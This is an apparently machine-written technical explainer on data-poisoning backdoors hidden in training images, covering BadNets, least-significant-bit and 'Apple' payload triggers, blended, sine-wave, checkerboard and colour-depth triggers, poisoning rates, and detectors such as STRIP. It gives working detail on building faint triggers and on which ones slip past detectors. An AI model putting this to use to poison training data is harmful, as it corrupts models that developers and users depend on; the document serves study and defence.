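# Detecting data-poisoning backdoors hidden in training images

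## What is a backdoor planted through training images?

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that makes it give an attacker's chosen answer, the *target class*, when a picture contains a particular signal, the *trigger*. On every other picture, the classifier works as its owner expects. An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the classifier itself, by altering some of the images it learns from. Planting a backdoor with these *poisoned images* is a form of data poisoning, the wider family of attacks that corrupt a model's training data.

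A trigger can be as obvious as a sticker or so faint that nobody looking at the picture would notice it. Understanding how a trigger can be that faint requires looking at the numbers that encode the picture.

### Pixels and bit planes

A computer stores a digital image as a grid of numbers. In a greyscale image, each cell, or pixel, holds a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image has three such grids, one each for red, green and blue. Each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs often used in backdoor research, measures 32 by 32 pixels and takes up 3,072 bytes, 1,024 for each colour (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

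The range stops at 255 because each value occupies eight binary digits, or bits. The value 178, for example, is 10110010 in binary. Each digit stands for a power of two, so this reads as 128 + 32 + 16 + 2. Here are four neighbouring pixels, the last of which lies across an edge, in shadow:

| Pixel value | 128s | 64s | 32s | 16s | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
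| 180 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 177 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 94 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row is one pixel, and each column is a small piece of a *bit plane*. A bit plane is the black-and-white picture made by taking the digit in the same position from every pixel in the image and painting the ones white and the zeros black. An eight-bit greyscale image has eight bit planes. The 128s plane is usually a crude but recognisable version of the photograph (in the table it marks the edge of the shadow), while the 1s plane tends to look like static.

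That last digit is the *least significant bit*, or LSB. Flipping the first digit of 178 gives 50, a glaring change, while flipping the last gives 179, a change of one step out of 255 that no viewer will see. This makes the lowest plane an obvious place to hide a string of bits.

### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights that takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each class. For each batch of labelled images, the training program computes a *loss*, a number that grows as the probability of the labelled class shrinks, and then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The program goes through the whole collection many times. Afterwards, the developer measures accuracy on a separate test set.

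During training, a model can learn to recognise a bird by its wings or by any other pattern that happens to go along with the label "bird", as long as using it lowers the loss. Poisoned images supply such a pattern. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, write the loss for poisoned training as the sum of the loss over the clean images and the loss over the poisoned ones, with the same weights used for both. A large network can usually make both losses small at once.

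### BadNets, from start to finish

The standard example comes from *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who worked with 8,612 images of US traffic signs, classed as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. Their trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. They pasted the square onto copies of stop-sign images, scaling it to the size of each sign, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. Then they trained a standard sign-detection network on the original and altered images together, without changing its architecture.

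| Test images | Ordinary network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs, correct | 89.7% | 87.8% |
| Clean speed-limit signs, correct | 88.3% | 82.9% |
| Clean warning signs, correct | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Average on clean signs | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Stop signs with the yellow square, read as speed limits | – | 90.3% |

They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

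Average accuracy on clean signs fell by only 0.7 points, which a developer would probably attribute to chance. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 5.4 points, and by 12 with another trigger, a picture of a bomb. Noticing such a drop requires a clean network for comparison, which a developer with only the poisoned data doesn't have. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 points.

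Ordinary accuracy testing misses the backdoor because the test images do not contain the trigger. The accuracy figure is an average over clean images, so the network could do anything with a yellow square without changing that figure. To find the backdoor by testing, the developer would have to test with the trigger, which means already knowing it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that developers can usually detect cruder poisoning, which is intended to make a model bad at everything, by watching the standard performance metrics.

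Gu and colleagues found signs of the backdoor in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network, one of the later stages of its image processing. Three groups of artificial neurons there became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

### What the attacker controls and what the defender sees

The attacker in BadNets had more control over training than a data poisoner needs. Gu and colleagues assumed that the victim had outsourced all of the training to a dishonest contractor. In some of the digit experiments, they adjusted the training settings to make the attack work, which someone who only contributes images can't do.

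In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted backdoors in face-recognition models through data alone, assuming that the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training set. With a training set of about 600,000 images and a pair of purple sunglasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate above 90%. The sunglasses could be blended into the poisoned images at only 20% strength, as long as they were at full strength when the attacker wore them to fool the trained model.

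The figure people tend to remember, 57 images in 600,000, or less than one in ten thousand, makes the attack look a little more impressive than it is. The dataset covered 1,283 people, so the average person had roughly 470 images, and 57 extra ones would make up about a tenth of that person's total.

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a recent detection method, uses a typical threat model. The attacker is a malicious contributor who can alter some of the images and, where the attack requires it, their labels, but has no control over the model or its training. The defender sees every image and label and can train any model, but doesn't know whether any images are poisoned. If some are, the defender doesn't know the trigger, the target class or the number of poisoned images.

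Yang and colleagues also assume the defender has a *clean reference set*, a small collection of images known to be unpoisoned. Theirs has 30 images per class by default, or 300 for CIFAR-10. Many detectors need a similar set, but it is hard to be sure that one is clean. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. The same study found that one poisoned image among 100 reference images could push one detector below random guessing. Defenders therefore need to know where their reference images came from, because inspecting them is not enough.

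### Dirty labels and clean labels

BadNets is a *dirty-label* attack, in which the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned images. It works very well, but anyone who checks the images against their labels can spot a stop sign labeled "speed limit".

Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that a simple filter can expose a backdoor that relies on mislabelled images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. Mislabelled images should get a high loss from such a classifier. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while 300 images picked at random would include fewer than one on average. The filter found only a fifth of the poisoned images, but a human inspector who saw 20 frogs and trucks labelled "bird", all with the same pattern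 in the corner, would recognise the attack.

In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so a picture of a bird is still correctly labelled "bird". Adding the trigger alone usually fails. When Tsipras and colleagues added the BadNets trigger to correctly labelled images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes, even with a quarter of the target class poisoned. A network that can already recognise a bird from its shape has a low loss on that image, so training does little to make it learn the trigger.

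Clean-label attackers therefore have to alter the poisoned images slightly, so that a person still sees a bird but a network finds the bird harder to recognise and the trigger becomes the easier cue. The label is correct, so it no longer helps the defender find the poisoned image, but the image now contains two alterations, where a dirty-label image needs only one. According to NIST, clean-label attacks also typically need more poisoned images but are the more realistic threat. In many projects, outsiders submit the data and somebody else assigns the labels.

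### Searching the data, the model or the inputs

Besides searching the training set for poisoned images, a defender can inspect the finished model or filter its inputs once it is in use. Trigger reconstruction, a common inspection method, uses optimisation to look for a pattern that reliably makes the model assign test images to a single class. NIST points out that such methods generally assume a fixed pattern, so they are poorly suited to triggers that vary from image to image. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes STRIP as a filter that rejects inputs for which the model's predictions have abnormally low entropy (a measure of uncertainty).

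Those two approaches are the only ones open to somebody who downloads a model and never sees its training data. A defender who has the data has good reason to start with it, because finding the poisoned images lets them delete those images and train again, and may also show who supplied them. In practice, inspecting the data often involves inspecting a model too. Many dataset detectors, including the one by Yang and colleagues, first train a model on the suspect images and then examine how it represents each of them. That model is used only to analyze the images, and the defender can discard it afterwards.

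### Measuring attacks and detectors

Four rates recur throughout the research, and a hypothetical example can illustrate all of them. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose an attacker takes 500 images that are not birds, adds a trigger to each and relabels them "bird".

The *poisoning rate* is the share of images that are poisoned. It is 1% over the whole training set (500 of 50,000 images) and about 9% within the target class (500 of the 5,500 images now labelled "bird"). The gap between the two rates grows with the number of classes. In one of the clean-label tests by Yang and colleagues, on a larger dataset called Tiny ImageNet, poisoning 0.25% of the whole set meant poisoning half of the target class.

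The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. If the target class is "bird", the CIFAR-10 test set has 9,000 images from other classes, and a trigger that makes the model call 8,550 of them birds has a success rate of 95%. Tsipras and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class, as this example does. The definition in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not exclude them. Counting the 1,000 real birds would give an accurate model with no backdoor a success rate of about 10%, so small differences between the rates reported in different papers don't mean much.

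The other two rates describe a detector. The *true positive rate* is the share of poisoned images that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. If it flags 490 of the 500 poisoned images and 990 of the 49,500 clean ones, its true positive rate is 98% and its false positive rate is 2%. Two thirds of the 1,480 flagged images are still clean, because the training set has far more clean images than poisoned ones. Removing the flagged images also leaves ten poisoned ones in the training set. Whether ten are enough to preserve the backdoor depends on the attack and can't be determined from either rate, so the defender has to retrain on the remaining images and measure the attack success rate again.

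Detectors differ mostly in how they trade missing poisoned images against flagging clean ones. Against the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the whole training set poisoned, the method of Yang and colleagues flagged 98.2% of the poisoned images and 1.02% of the clean ones, or about 500 clean images. In the same test, an earlier detector, PSBD, flagged every poisoned image but also 11.31% of the clean ones. A defender who deleted everything PSBD flagged would lose about 5,600 clean images to remove 500 poisoned ones.

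## How can the lowest bits of an image carry a trigger?

The simplest way to hide data in an image is to overwrite the last bit of each pixel value with one bit of the data. Steganographers call this *LSB replacement*. Suppose a pixel value is 142, which is 10001110 in binary. If the next bit of the data is 1, the value becomes 143, or 10001111. If the next bit is 0, the value stays at 142 because it already ends in 0.

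Text normally takes up eight bits per character, so one letter needs eight values. Here is the letter A, 01000001, going into a row of eight greyscale pixels:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before | 143 | 142 | 140 | 140 | 141 | 144 | 146 | 142 |
| Bit of "A" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value after | 142 | 143 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 144 | 146 | 143 |

Four of the eight values change, each by one step. In a real photograph, about half would change too, because the lowest bit of a pixel value is about equally likely to be 0 or 1 and so already matches the payload about half the time.

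Unlike a message in ordinary steganography, the hidden text in a backdoor attack doesn't need a reader. It is only a convenient way to produce a long string of bits. The attacker needs the same string to appear in every poisoned image, so that it occurs together with the target label in the training data.

### The word "Apple" as a trigger

In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020) built a trigger by writing the word "Apple" 100 times into the lowest bits of an image. The text is 500 characters, or 4,000 bits, but a 32 by 32 colour image has only 3,072 values. The text therefore fills the whole lowest bit plane, and the remaining 928 bits go into the next plane up, starting again from the beginning of the image. Flipping the lowest bit changes a value by one step and flipping the next bit changes it by two, so no value changes by more than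 three steps out of 255.

They started from a network already trained on clean data. They chose a target class and one *source class*, the only class whose images the trigger was meant to affect. They wrote the payload into some of the source-class images, relabelled those images as the target class, mixed them with the clean training set and trained the network further. This is a dirty-label attack, even though the images look normal.

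On CIFAR-10, poisoning 4% of the source class (200 images, or 0.4% of the training set) gave an attack success rate of 96.6%. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, reaching 95.11% took poisoning 22% of the source class. Li and colleagues measured success only on test images from the source class, so the 96.6% doesn't mean that the model would assign any image carrying the payload to the target class.

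A network trained on stop signs labelled "speed limit" might confuse the two signs even if the images contain no payload. As a control in their traffic-sign experiment, Li and colleagues therefore trained a second set of networks on images that they had relabelled but not otherwise altered.

| Source class → target class | Attack success, payload and new label | Attack success, new label only | Clean accuracy, payload and new label | Clean accuracy, new label only |
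|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop → speed limit | 92.59% | 0.00% | 96.78% | 97.32% |
| Warning → stop | 98.89% | 2.05% | 97.26% | 97.53% |
| Speed limit → warning | 96.41% | 0.00% | 96.83% | 97.02% |

So the wrong labels alone don't produce the effect, and the network must be responding to the altered bits. The control doesn't show whether the network learned this particular string or just a general disturbance of the lowest bits. Filling the same bits with fresh random values in each test image would have shown which.

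Li and colleagues also compared their trigger with those in BadNets, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In this test, the attacker wants the model to classify a 4 as a 7.

| Trigger | Share of source class poisoned | Epochs of retraining | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one pixel | 50% | 80 | 99.49% | 99.11% |
| BadNets, four-pixel pattern | 10% | 5 | 99.19% | 99.22% |
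| "Apple" payload, 500 characters | 10% | 20 | 98.17% | 99.01% |

Li and colleagues correctly stress that their payload is easier to learn than the single pixel, but the network learned the four-pixel pattern in a quarter of the time it took to learn the payload.

Li and colleagues tried all 90 combinations of source and target digits, and the attack's success varied between them. It was least successful at turning a 2 into a 6, which worked on only 68.22% of the triggered images. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.5% to 96.19% in the worst case.

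A larger limitation is that the attacker has to control the training, as in BadNets. Li and colleagues consider a dishonest cloud service that retrains an existing model for a customer. On MNIST, they also chose a small batch size and a small learning rate to help the network learn the payload.

### Why a network can learn such a faint signal

A network can detect one-step changes in pixel values even when the picture itself varies by a hundred steps or more from place to place, because the small changes add up across many pixels while the picture's own variation mostly cancels out.

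Where the payload bit is 1, LSB replacement raises the value by one in about half of the images and leaves it unchanged in the rest, so the value rises by 0.5 on average. Where the payload bit is 0, the value falls by 0.5 on average. These shifts add up in a score that sums the values at positions where the payload bit is 1 and subtracts the values at positions where it is 0. Writing the payload into an image raises this score by about 0.5 per position, or 1,536 over the 3,072 positions in the lowest bit plane.

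The picture's content also raises the score in some images and lowers it in others. A network can remove much of that content by subtracting the surrounding values from each pixel, which cancels the smooth parts of the photograph. Suppose that what remains at each place is random and typically about 10 steps in size. Random contributions partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of places, reaching about 550 over 3,072 places. The payload adds 1,536, which is clearly larger than that variation. With only 100 places, the payload would add 50 to a score that varies by about 100, so it would be hard to notice in any one image.

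This toy calculation uses a made-up value of 10 and treats leftovers in neighbouring pixels as independent, which they are not. But the early layers of an image classifier mostly add up weighted pixel values, and training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. If a fixed pattern of weights separates the poisoned images from the rest, training has a good chance of finding it.

The argument depends on the pattern being the same from image to image. *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused* (Pibre, Pasquet and colleagues, 2015) provides good evidence that this matters. The researchers trained networks to tell unaltered greyscale photographs from copies that each contained 0.4 bits of hidden data per pixel. The hiding program, S-UNIWARD, uses a secret key to generate the pseudo-random numbers that help determine which pixels to change.

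The best network was wrong 7.4% of the time when every image used the same key, but the same design was wrong 45.31% of the time, close to chance, when each image had its own key. A larger network reduced that error to 38.10%. With a reused key, some pixels changed in almost every altered image and others never did, so the network could learn which pixels to check. It did just as well on photographs from cameras absent from its training data, with an error of 5.16%, which suggests it had learned the pattern of changes and not some quirk of the photographs.

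Reusing a key is a mistake in steganography, but a backdoor attacker does it on purpose because a network can only learn to link a label to a pattern that recurs. A defender can look for that repetition across many images, even if no single image looks suspicious.

In this experiment, Pibre and colleagues put a fixed filter in front of their networks to remove the smooth parts of the image, and found that training was much slower without it. They also left out pooling, which many networks use to merge neighbouring values and shrink the image, because it blurred away the signal. An ordinary classifier lacks these adaptations and is probably worse at finding such patterns, although the results on CIFAR-10 show that it can be good enough.

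In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) analyze triggers that add the same shift to every image. They count an attack as successful if the poisoned model's error, on both clean and triggered inputs, is of the same order as a clean model's error on clean inputs. For Gaussian (bell-curve) data, they prove that a trigger of a given size works best in the direction in which clean data vary least. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a shift in that direction succeeds however small it is. If the data vary at least a little in every direction, the shift needs a minimum size to succeed, and the square of that size grows with the logarithm of the number of training images.

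Photographs hardly vary in many directions in pixel space. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a photograph rarely contains much of any particular fine, rapidly alternating pattern, such as a long string of bits laid over the pixels. Wang and colleagues offer these low-variation directions as an explanation for why invisible triggers work. LSB replacement fits their theory only roughly, because it overwrites digits instead of adding a fixed shift, and because camera noise causes some variation in every direction.

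A trigger with larger pixel values still works more often. Wang and colleagues used a small square in the corner of CIFAR-10 images as the trigger. When they raised its pixel value from 15 to 30, the share of triggered images that the model misclassified as the attacker intended rose from 87% to 99%.

### Longer payloads also make larger changes

Li and colleagues varied the length of the trigger text on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the source class poisoned. The network needed 300 epochs of retraining to settle with 200 characters, but only 11 with 600. They conclude that larger triggers are easier to inject. The attack success rate also rose with the length of the text.

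The longer payload covers more places, but it also changes some values by a larger amount, so coverage alone may not explain the difference. The 200 characters make 1,600 bits, which fit into about half of the lowest plane. The 600 characters make 4,800 bits, which fill the lowest plane and more than half of the second, where each flipped bit changes a value by two instead of one.

If half of the overwritten digits flip, the short payload changes about 800 values by one step, while the long one flips about 1,536 digits in the lowest plane and 864 in the second. The sum of the squared changes, a common measure of a disturbance's strength, is about 800 for the short payload and about 5,000 for the long one, and more than two thirds of the 5,000 comes from the second plane. So the drop from 300 epochs to 11 reflects a signal that changes more values and changes some of them by more, and the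 comparison can't separate the two effects.

A payload of 384 characters would exactly fill the lowest bit plane of a CIFAR-10 image. The standard payload is 500 characters, so the main results of this "least significant bit" attack also rely on the second-least significant bit.

### Is the payload really invisible?

In CIFAR-10 images, the trigger is almost certainly invisible, since it changes pixel values by at most three steps, scattered over the photograph. Li and colleagues support this claim with two similarity scores. PASS compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images after aligning them, and equals 1 if they are identical. LPIPS measures how differently a neural network represents the two images, and equals 0 if they are identical. Both scores are meant to approximate human judgement, but neither involves showing the images to people.

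| Dataset | PASS, "Apple" payload | PASS, BadNets single pixel | LPIPS, "Apple" payload | LPIPS, BadNets single pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.9994 | 0.9890 | 0.000027 | 0.0068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9997 | 0.9916 | 0.00014 | 0.0079 |
| GTSRB | 0.9997 | 0.9909 | 0.00012 | 0.0063 |

The MNIST row is hard to believe. An MNIST image is greyscale and measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it has 784 values. When a payload is too long for one bit plane, the method of Li and colleagues returns to the start of the image and continues in the next plane up. A payload of 4,000 bits would therefore fill five planes and put another 80 bits in the sixth, where flipping a bit changes a pixel's value by 32.

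That would leave visible marks. Most of an MNIST image is pure black, with a value of 0. Every letter of the alphabet has a 1 as the second of its eight bits, and because 784 is a multiple of eight, those second bits would fall on the same pixels in each of the five planes. One background pixel in eight would go from 0 to at least 31. That is still a dark grey, but the dots would form a regular pattern across the black background, and such an image seems unlikely to score better than one with a single altered pixel. Perhaps Li and colleagues enlarged the digits or cut the payload short, but the attack as they describe it would be visible on MNIST.

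This also undermines their suggestion to use a larger trigger for the digit pairs on which the attack did badly, because a larger trigger would be even easier to see on images this small.

The same text covers a smaller share of a larger image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 150,528 values, so 4,000 bits would cover less than 3% of its lowest plane. An attacker would have to lengthen or repeat the text to cover as much of the image as on CIFAR-10. The number of characters therefore means little without the size of the image, and a defender should consider how many planes the payload fills.

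### What later work found

A later attack better shows what LSB triggers can do when the attacker controls only some of the data. *LBP-LSB Co-Optimisation for Dynamic Unseen Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses a small picture instead of text as its payload. The method first turns the picture into a texture code that records which of each pixel's eight neighbours are at least as bright as it is. It then writes part of that code into a 16 by 16 block of the CIFAR-10 image, at a position that varies between images.

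With 10% of the whole training set poisoned, the attack success rate was 99.43%. But this version overwrites the lowest four bits of each value in the block, which can change a value by up to 15 steps. It uses four bits because success rose significantly with the number of bits in tests of one to four. Success was low at small poisoning rates and became high only when 5% to 10% of the training set was poisoned.

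That is far more than the 0.4% that was enough for Li and colleagues. The two attacks differ too much for a clean comparison, as the later one covers only a quarter of the image and has to work on every class. But retraining a finished model on one source class looks much easier than planting the backdoor through data alone, and the 0.4% is a poor guide to what a malicious contributor would need.

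The block can change position between images and still work as a trigger if its content stays the same, because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image. Fixing the position gave a success rate of 99.73%, hardly higher than varying it, though training settled after about 18 epochs instead of 25. However, *LBP-LSB Co-Optimisation for Dynamic Unseen Backdoor Attacks* reports that the detectors STRIP, SCAN and TeCo could identify the backdoor because every poisoned image contained an identical payload.

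Plain LSB triggers can also be fragile under defences that interfere with training. One such defence, D-BR, flags images whose features react unusually to transformations, then trains the backdoor out of the model. In the same work, D-BR reduced the success rate of a variant without the texture code to 6.96% on CIFAR-10, but the rate remained at 96.45% on Tiny ImageNet. The suggested explanation is that larger and more complex images protect the trigger better. That may be right, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, including the number of classes, so neither figure is a reliable guide to a new dataset.

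In *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022) looked for the smallest change to an image that could still work as a trigger. Their trigger raises or lowers a few color values by a single step. On traffic signs resized to 128 by 128 pixels, it altered about 0.73% of the values, or roughly 360 out of 49,152, and succeeded 99.87% of the time. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, it altered about 2.2% of the values and succeeded 99.96% of the time.

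These numbers seem to contradict the argument that a faint trigger needs thousands of places, but the attacker in this case runs the entire training process. A second network chooses which values to alter in each image and trains together with the classifier, so the two adapt to each other. The experiment shows how small a change a classifier can respond to when someone designs it to do so. A contributor who supplies finished images and has no control over training can't rely on a change this small.

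All these attacks also work only if the exact pixel values reach the training program. Saving an image in a lossy format such as JPEG alters many of the low bits, and *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) found that stronger compression substantially reduces the success of invisible triggers.

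## How can brightness, colour depth or faint noise carry a trigger?

An attacker willing to change pixel values by more than two or three steps can use triggers other than a string of bits, such as a fixed pattern of lighter and darker pixels, a slight loss of colour depth, faint noise that differs from image to image, or a small distortion of the picture's geometry. The exact pixel changes can vary between poisoned images, as long as those images share something that rarely occurs in clean ones.

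### Blending one picture into another

Chen and colleagues used blending to fade their sunglasses trigger to 20% strength. Each pixel of the poisoned image is a weighted average of the original value x and the trigger's value t, with a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1:

new value = (1 − λ)x + λt

If the mixing weight λ is 0.1 and the trigger pixel is 200, an image pixel of 100 becomes 110 and one of 190 becomes 191. Every poisoned image uses the same trigger picture and mixing weight, but the size of the change depends on the original pixel. With this λ, blending also reduces the original image's contrast by a tenth wherever the trigger covers it.

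### Ramps and waves of brightness

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, added a smooth pattern to the whole image. Other researchers call their attack SIG. Its best-known pattern is a horizontal sine wave:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf / m)

Here v is the amount added to the pixel in row i and column j, m is the number of columns, f is the number of waves across the image, and Δ is the strength. On an image 32 pixels wide, with Δ = 20 and f = 6, the first six columns change by about +18, +14, −8, −20, −8 and +14. Every row gets the same changes, so faint vertical stripes appear.

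For handwritten digits, the attack used a ramp, v(i, j) = jΔ / m, which rises from almost nothing at the left edge to Δ at the right. A network can easily detect the ramp because a digit's background is nearly uniform. In tests, the ramp was hard to detect in the busier traffic-sign images, so the attack used the wave for those instead.

SIG is a clean-label attack. The table gives its success rates on digits for four target classes, with a training strength of 30.

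| Share of target class poisoned | Strength at test time | Target 2 | Target 4 | Target 7 | Target 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 77% | 23% | 28% | 67% |
| 30% | 30 | 71% | 67% | 49% | 73% |
| 40% | 30 | 85% | 69% | 70% | 91% |
| 40% | 60 | 96% | 88% | 86% | 99% |

The attack's success fell rapidly when less than 20% of the target class was poisoned. Doubling the trigger's strength at test time helped a lot, and this has little downside for the attacker because the stronger signal never appears in the training data.

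Tsipras and colleagues made the poisoned images harder to recognise to get their clean-label attack to work, but Barni and colleagues did not. A pattern that covers the whole image may be easier to learn than a small square in the corner, but the two teams used different datasets, so the comparison is only rough.

The traffic-sign results were weaker. With 20% of the target class poisoned and Δ = 20, success ranged from 26% to 73% across four target signs at the lowest test strength, and from 78% to 93% at the highest. These figures overstate the attack's overall success because they average only the seven easiest of the fifteen classes to attack. Barni and colleagues also concede that the wave is not perfectly invisible at this strength.

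### Scattering the change at random

A regular wave is easy to recognise once someone has noticed it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, replaced it with a random pattern, which they construct in three steps:

1. For each cell of a coarse grid, and separately for red, green and blue, choose +m or −m at random.
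2. Enlarge each cell into a block of identical values, so that the pattern survives blurring.
3. Mirror the result, so that flipping the image leaves it unchanged.

They then add this one pattern to the middle of every poisoned image.

To estimate how strong the trigger has to be, they use the same kind of score as in the calculation for LSB payloads. If the pattern covers M pixel values, they put the chance of recognising the trigger at

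1 − Q((m/2) √(M/C))

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds z. C is the average squared pixel value, or about 21,700 if all values from 0 to 255 are equally common. A strength of 10 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image gives a chance of about 97%. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values, so a seventh of that strength, about 1.4 steps, would do equally well.

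Larger images can probably hide fainter triggers, but the formula is only a rough guide because, like the LSB calculation, it treats neighbouring pixels as independent. The blocks make the error worse because all the pixels in a block count in the same direction, so their shared brightness adds up instead of cancelling.

With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned and relabelled, five random trigger patterns of strength 4 succeeded 95.30% to 97.63% of the time. A pattern of strength 1 still succeeded 92.48% of the time. Wang, Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker runs the training, but they describe ordinary training, so someone who only contributes images might do about as well.

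### Why a checkerboard works so well

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, asked which fixed pattern would stand out most from natural images. Their answer was a pattern that makes neighbouring pixels alternately lighter and darker, like a chessboard, with the same change in all three colour channels.

They measure how far a pattern δ of strength α separates triggered images from clean ones by

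(α² / 2) δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pixel value varies and how the values vary together. The result is large when the pattern lies in a direction in which clean images hardly vary. This is the same idea as in the theory of Wang, Kundu and colleagues.

Estimating Σ would require a lot of data, so Yang and colleagues assume only that adjacent pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. Under that assumption, the best pattern makes adjacent pixels differ as much as possible. If every entry in the pattern lies between −1 and +1, two neighbours can differ by at most 2. A checkerboard reaches that limit for every horizontal and vertical pair, because each light square shares edges only with dark ones. The only other pattern that does so is the same checkerboard with its colours swapped.

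The attack is clean-label and needs very few images. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 20 of the 5,000 images in the target class, at a strength of 10, gave a success rate of 95.72%. SIG reached 0.36% with the same number of poisoned images and the same maximum change. With a single poisoned image, the checkerboard succeeded 74.41% of the time. A model trained on clean data assigned only 5.20% of images with the checkerboard to the target class, so the pattern alone doesn't account for the attack's success.

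Yang and colleagues also compared the checkerboard with other patterns under the same conditions:

| Pattern, 20 clean-label images at strength 10 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random values between −10 and +10 | 0.64% |
| Random choice of −10 or +10 at each pixel | 4.15% |
| Checkerboard with squares of 2 × 2 pixels | 33.93% |
| One-pixel horizontal stripes | 58.44% |
| One-pixel vertical stripes | 84.01% |
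| Pattern computed from CIFAR-10's covariance, colours free to differ | 10.23% |
| Pattern computed from CIFAR-10's covariance, same in all colours | 93.48% |
| One-pixel checkerboard | 95.72% |

The ranking of the random patterns, the larger squares and the checkerboard fits the argument well. But the pattern computed from the formula, with each colour free to vary, succeeded only 10.23% of the time. The theory doesn't explain why some statistically distinctive patterns aren't easy for a network to learn. Yang and colleagues restrict the trigger to brightness because they expect networks to rely on it more consistently than on colour. The results support this expectation, at least on CIFAR-10.

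The random ±10 pattern did badly here, although Wang, Zhao and colleagues got over 90% with a similar one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues used 2,500 relabelled images, while Yang and colleagues used 20 with correct labels. An attacker who controls a large enough share of the data can succeed with a much less efficient pattern.

Twenty poisoned images aren't enough for every dataset or model either. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, an attack with a success rate of 83.76% required a strength of 16 and poisoned 520 of the 1,300 images in the target class, or 40%. On CIFAR-10, attacks on a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, succeeded only 35.77% of the time with 20 poisoned images and 53.58% with 100.

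### Reducing the colour depth

Colour depth is the number of bits that encode each colour value, normally eight. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, use a slight reduction in colour depth as the trigger. They round each value x to the nearest level that d bits can represent:

T(x) = 255 × round(x(2ᵈ − 1) / 255) / (2ᵈ − 1)

Their default is five bits, which leaves 32 levels about 8.2 steps apart. For a pixel value of 143, multiplying by 31/255 gives 17.38, which rounds to 17. Converting back gives 139.8, which the computer stores as 140. Rounding never moves a value by more than about four steps.

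Rounding alone can turn a smooth sky into visible bands, because every 143 becomes 140. Wang, Zhai and Ma avoid this with Floyd–Steinberg dithering, a standard technique that passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. Rounding the 143 down leaves an error of 3.2 steps. In the usual version, the pixel to its right receives 7/16 of that error, or 1.4 steps, and the three nearest pixels in the row below share the rest. If the pixel to the right was also 143, it rises to 144.4, which is closer to the next level up, so it becomes 148. Across the sky, a mixture of 140s and 148s keeps the average close to 143.

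The same rule alters every poisoned image, but subtracting the original from the poisoned version gives a different result each time, because the rounding error at each pixel depends on its original value and on the errors passed from its neighbours. Every poisoned image still contains at most 32 distinct values in each colour channel, which is unusual for a photograph.

The reported success rates are 99.91% on CIFAR-10 and 99.96% on traffic signs, for an attacker who controls the entire training process. Wang, Zhai and Ma replace the ordinary classification loss with a contrastive one, which compares images with each other. They also generate other small changes that would push an image towards the target class, and train the network to ignore them, so that only the reduced colour depth triggers the backdoor.

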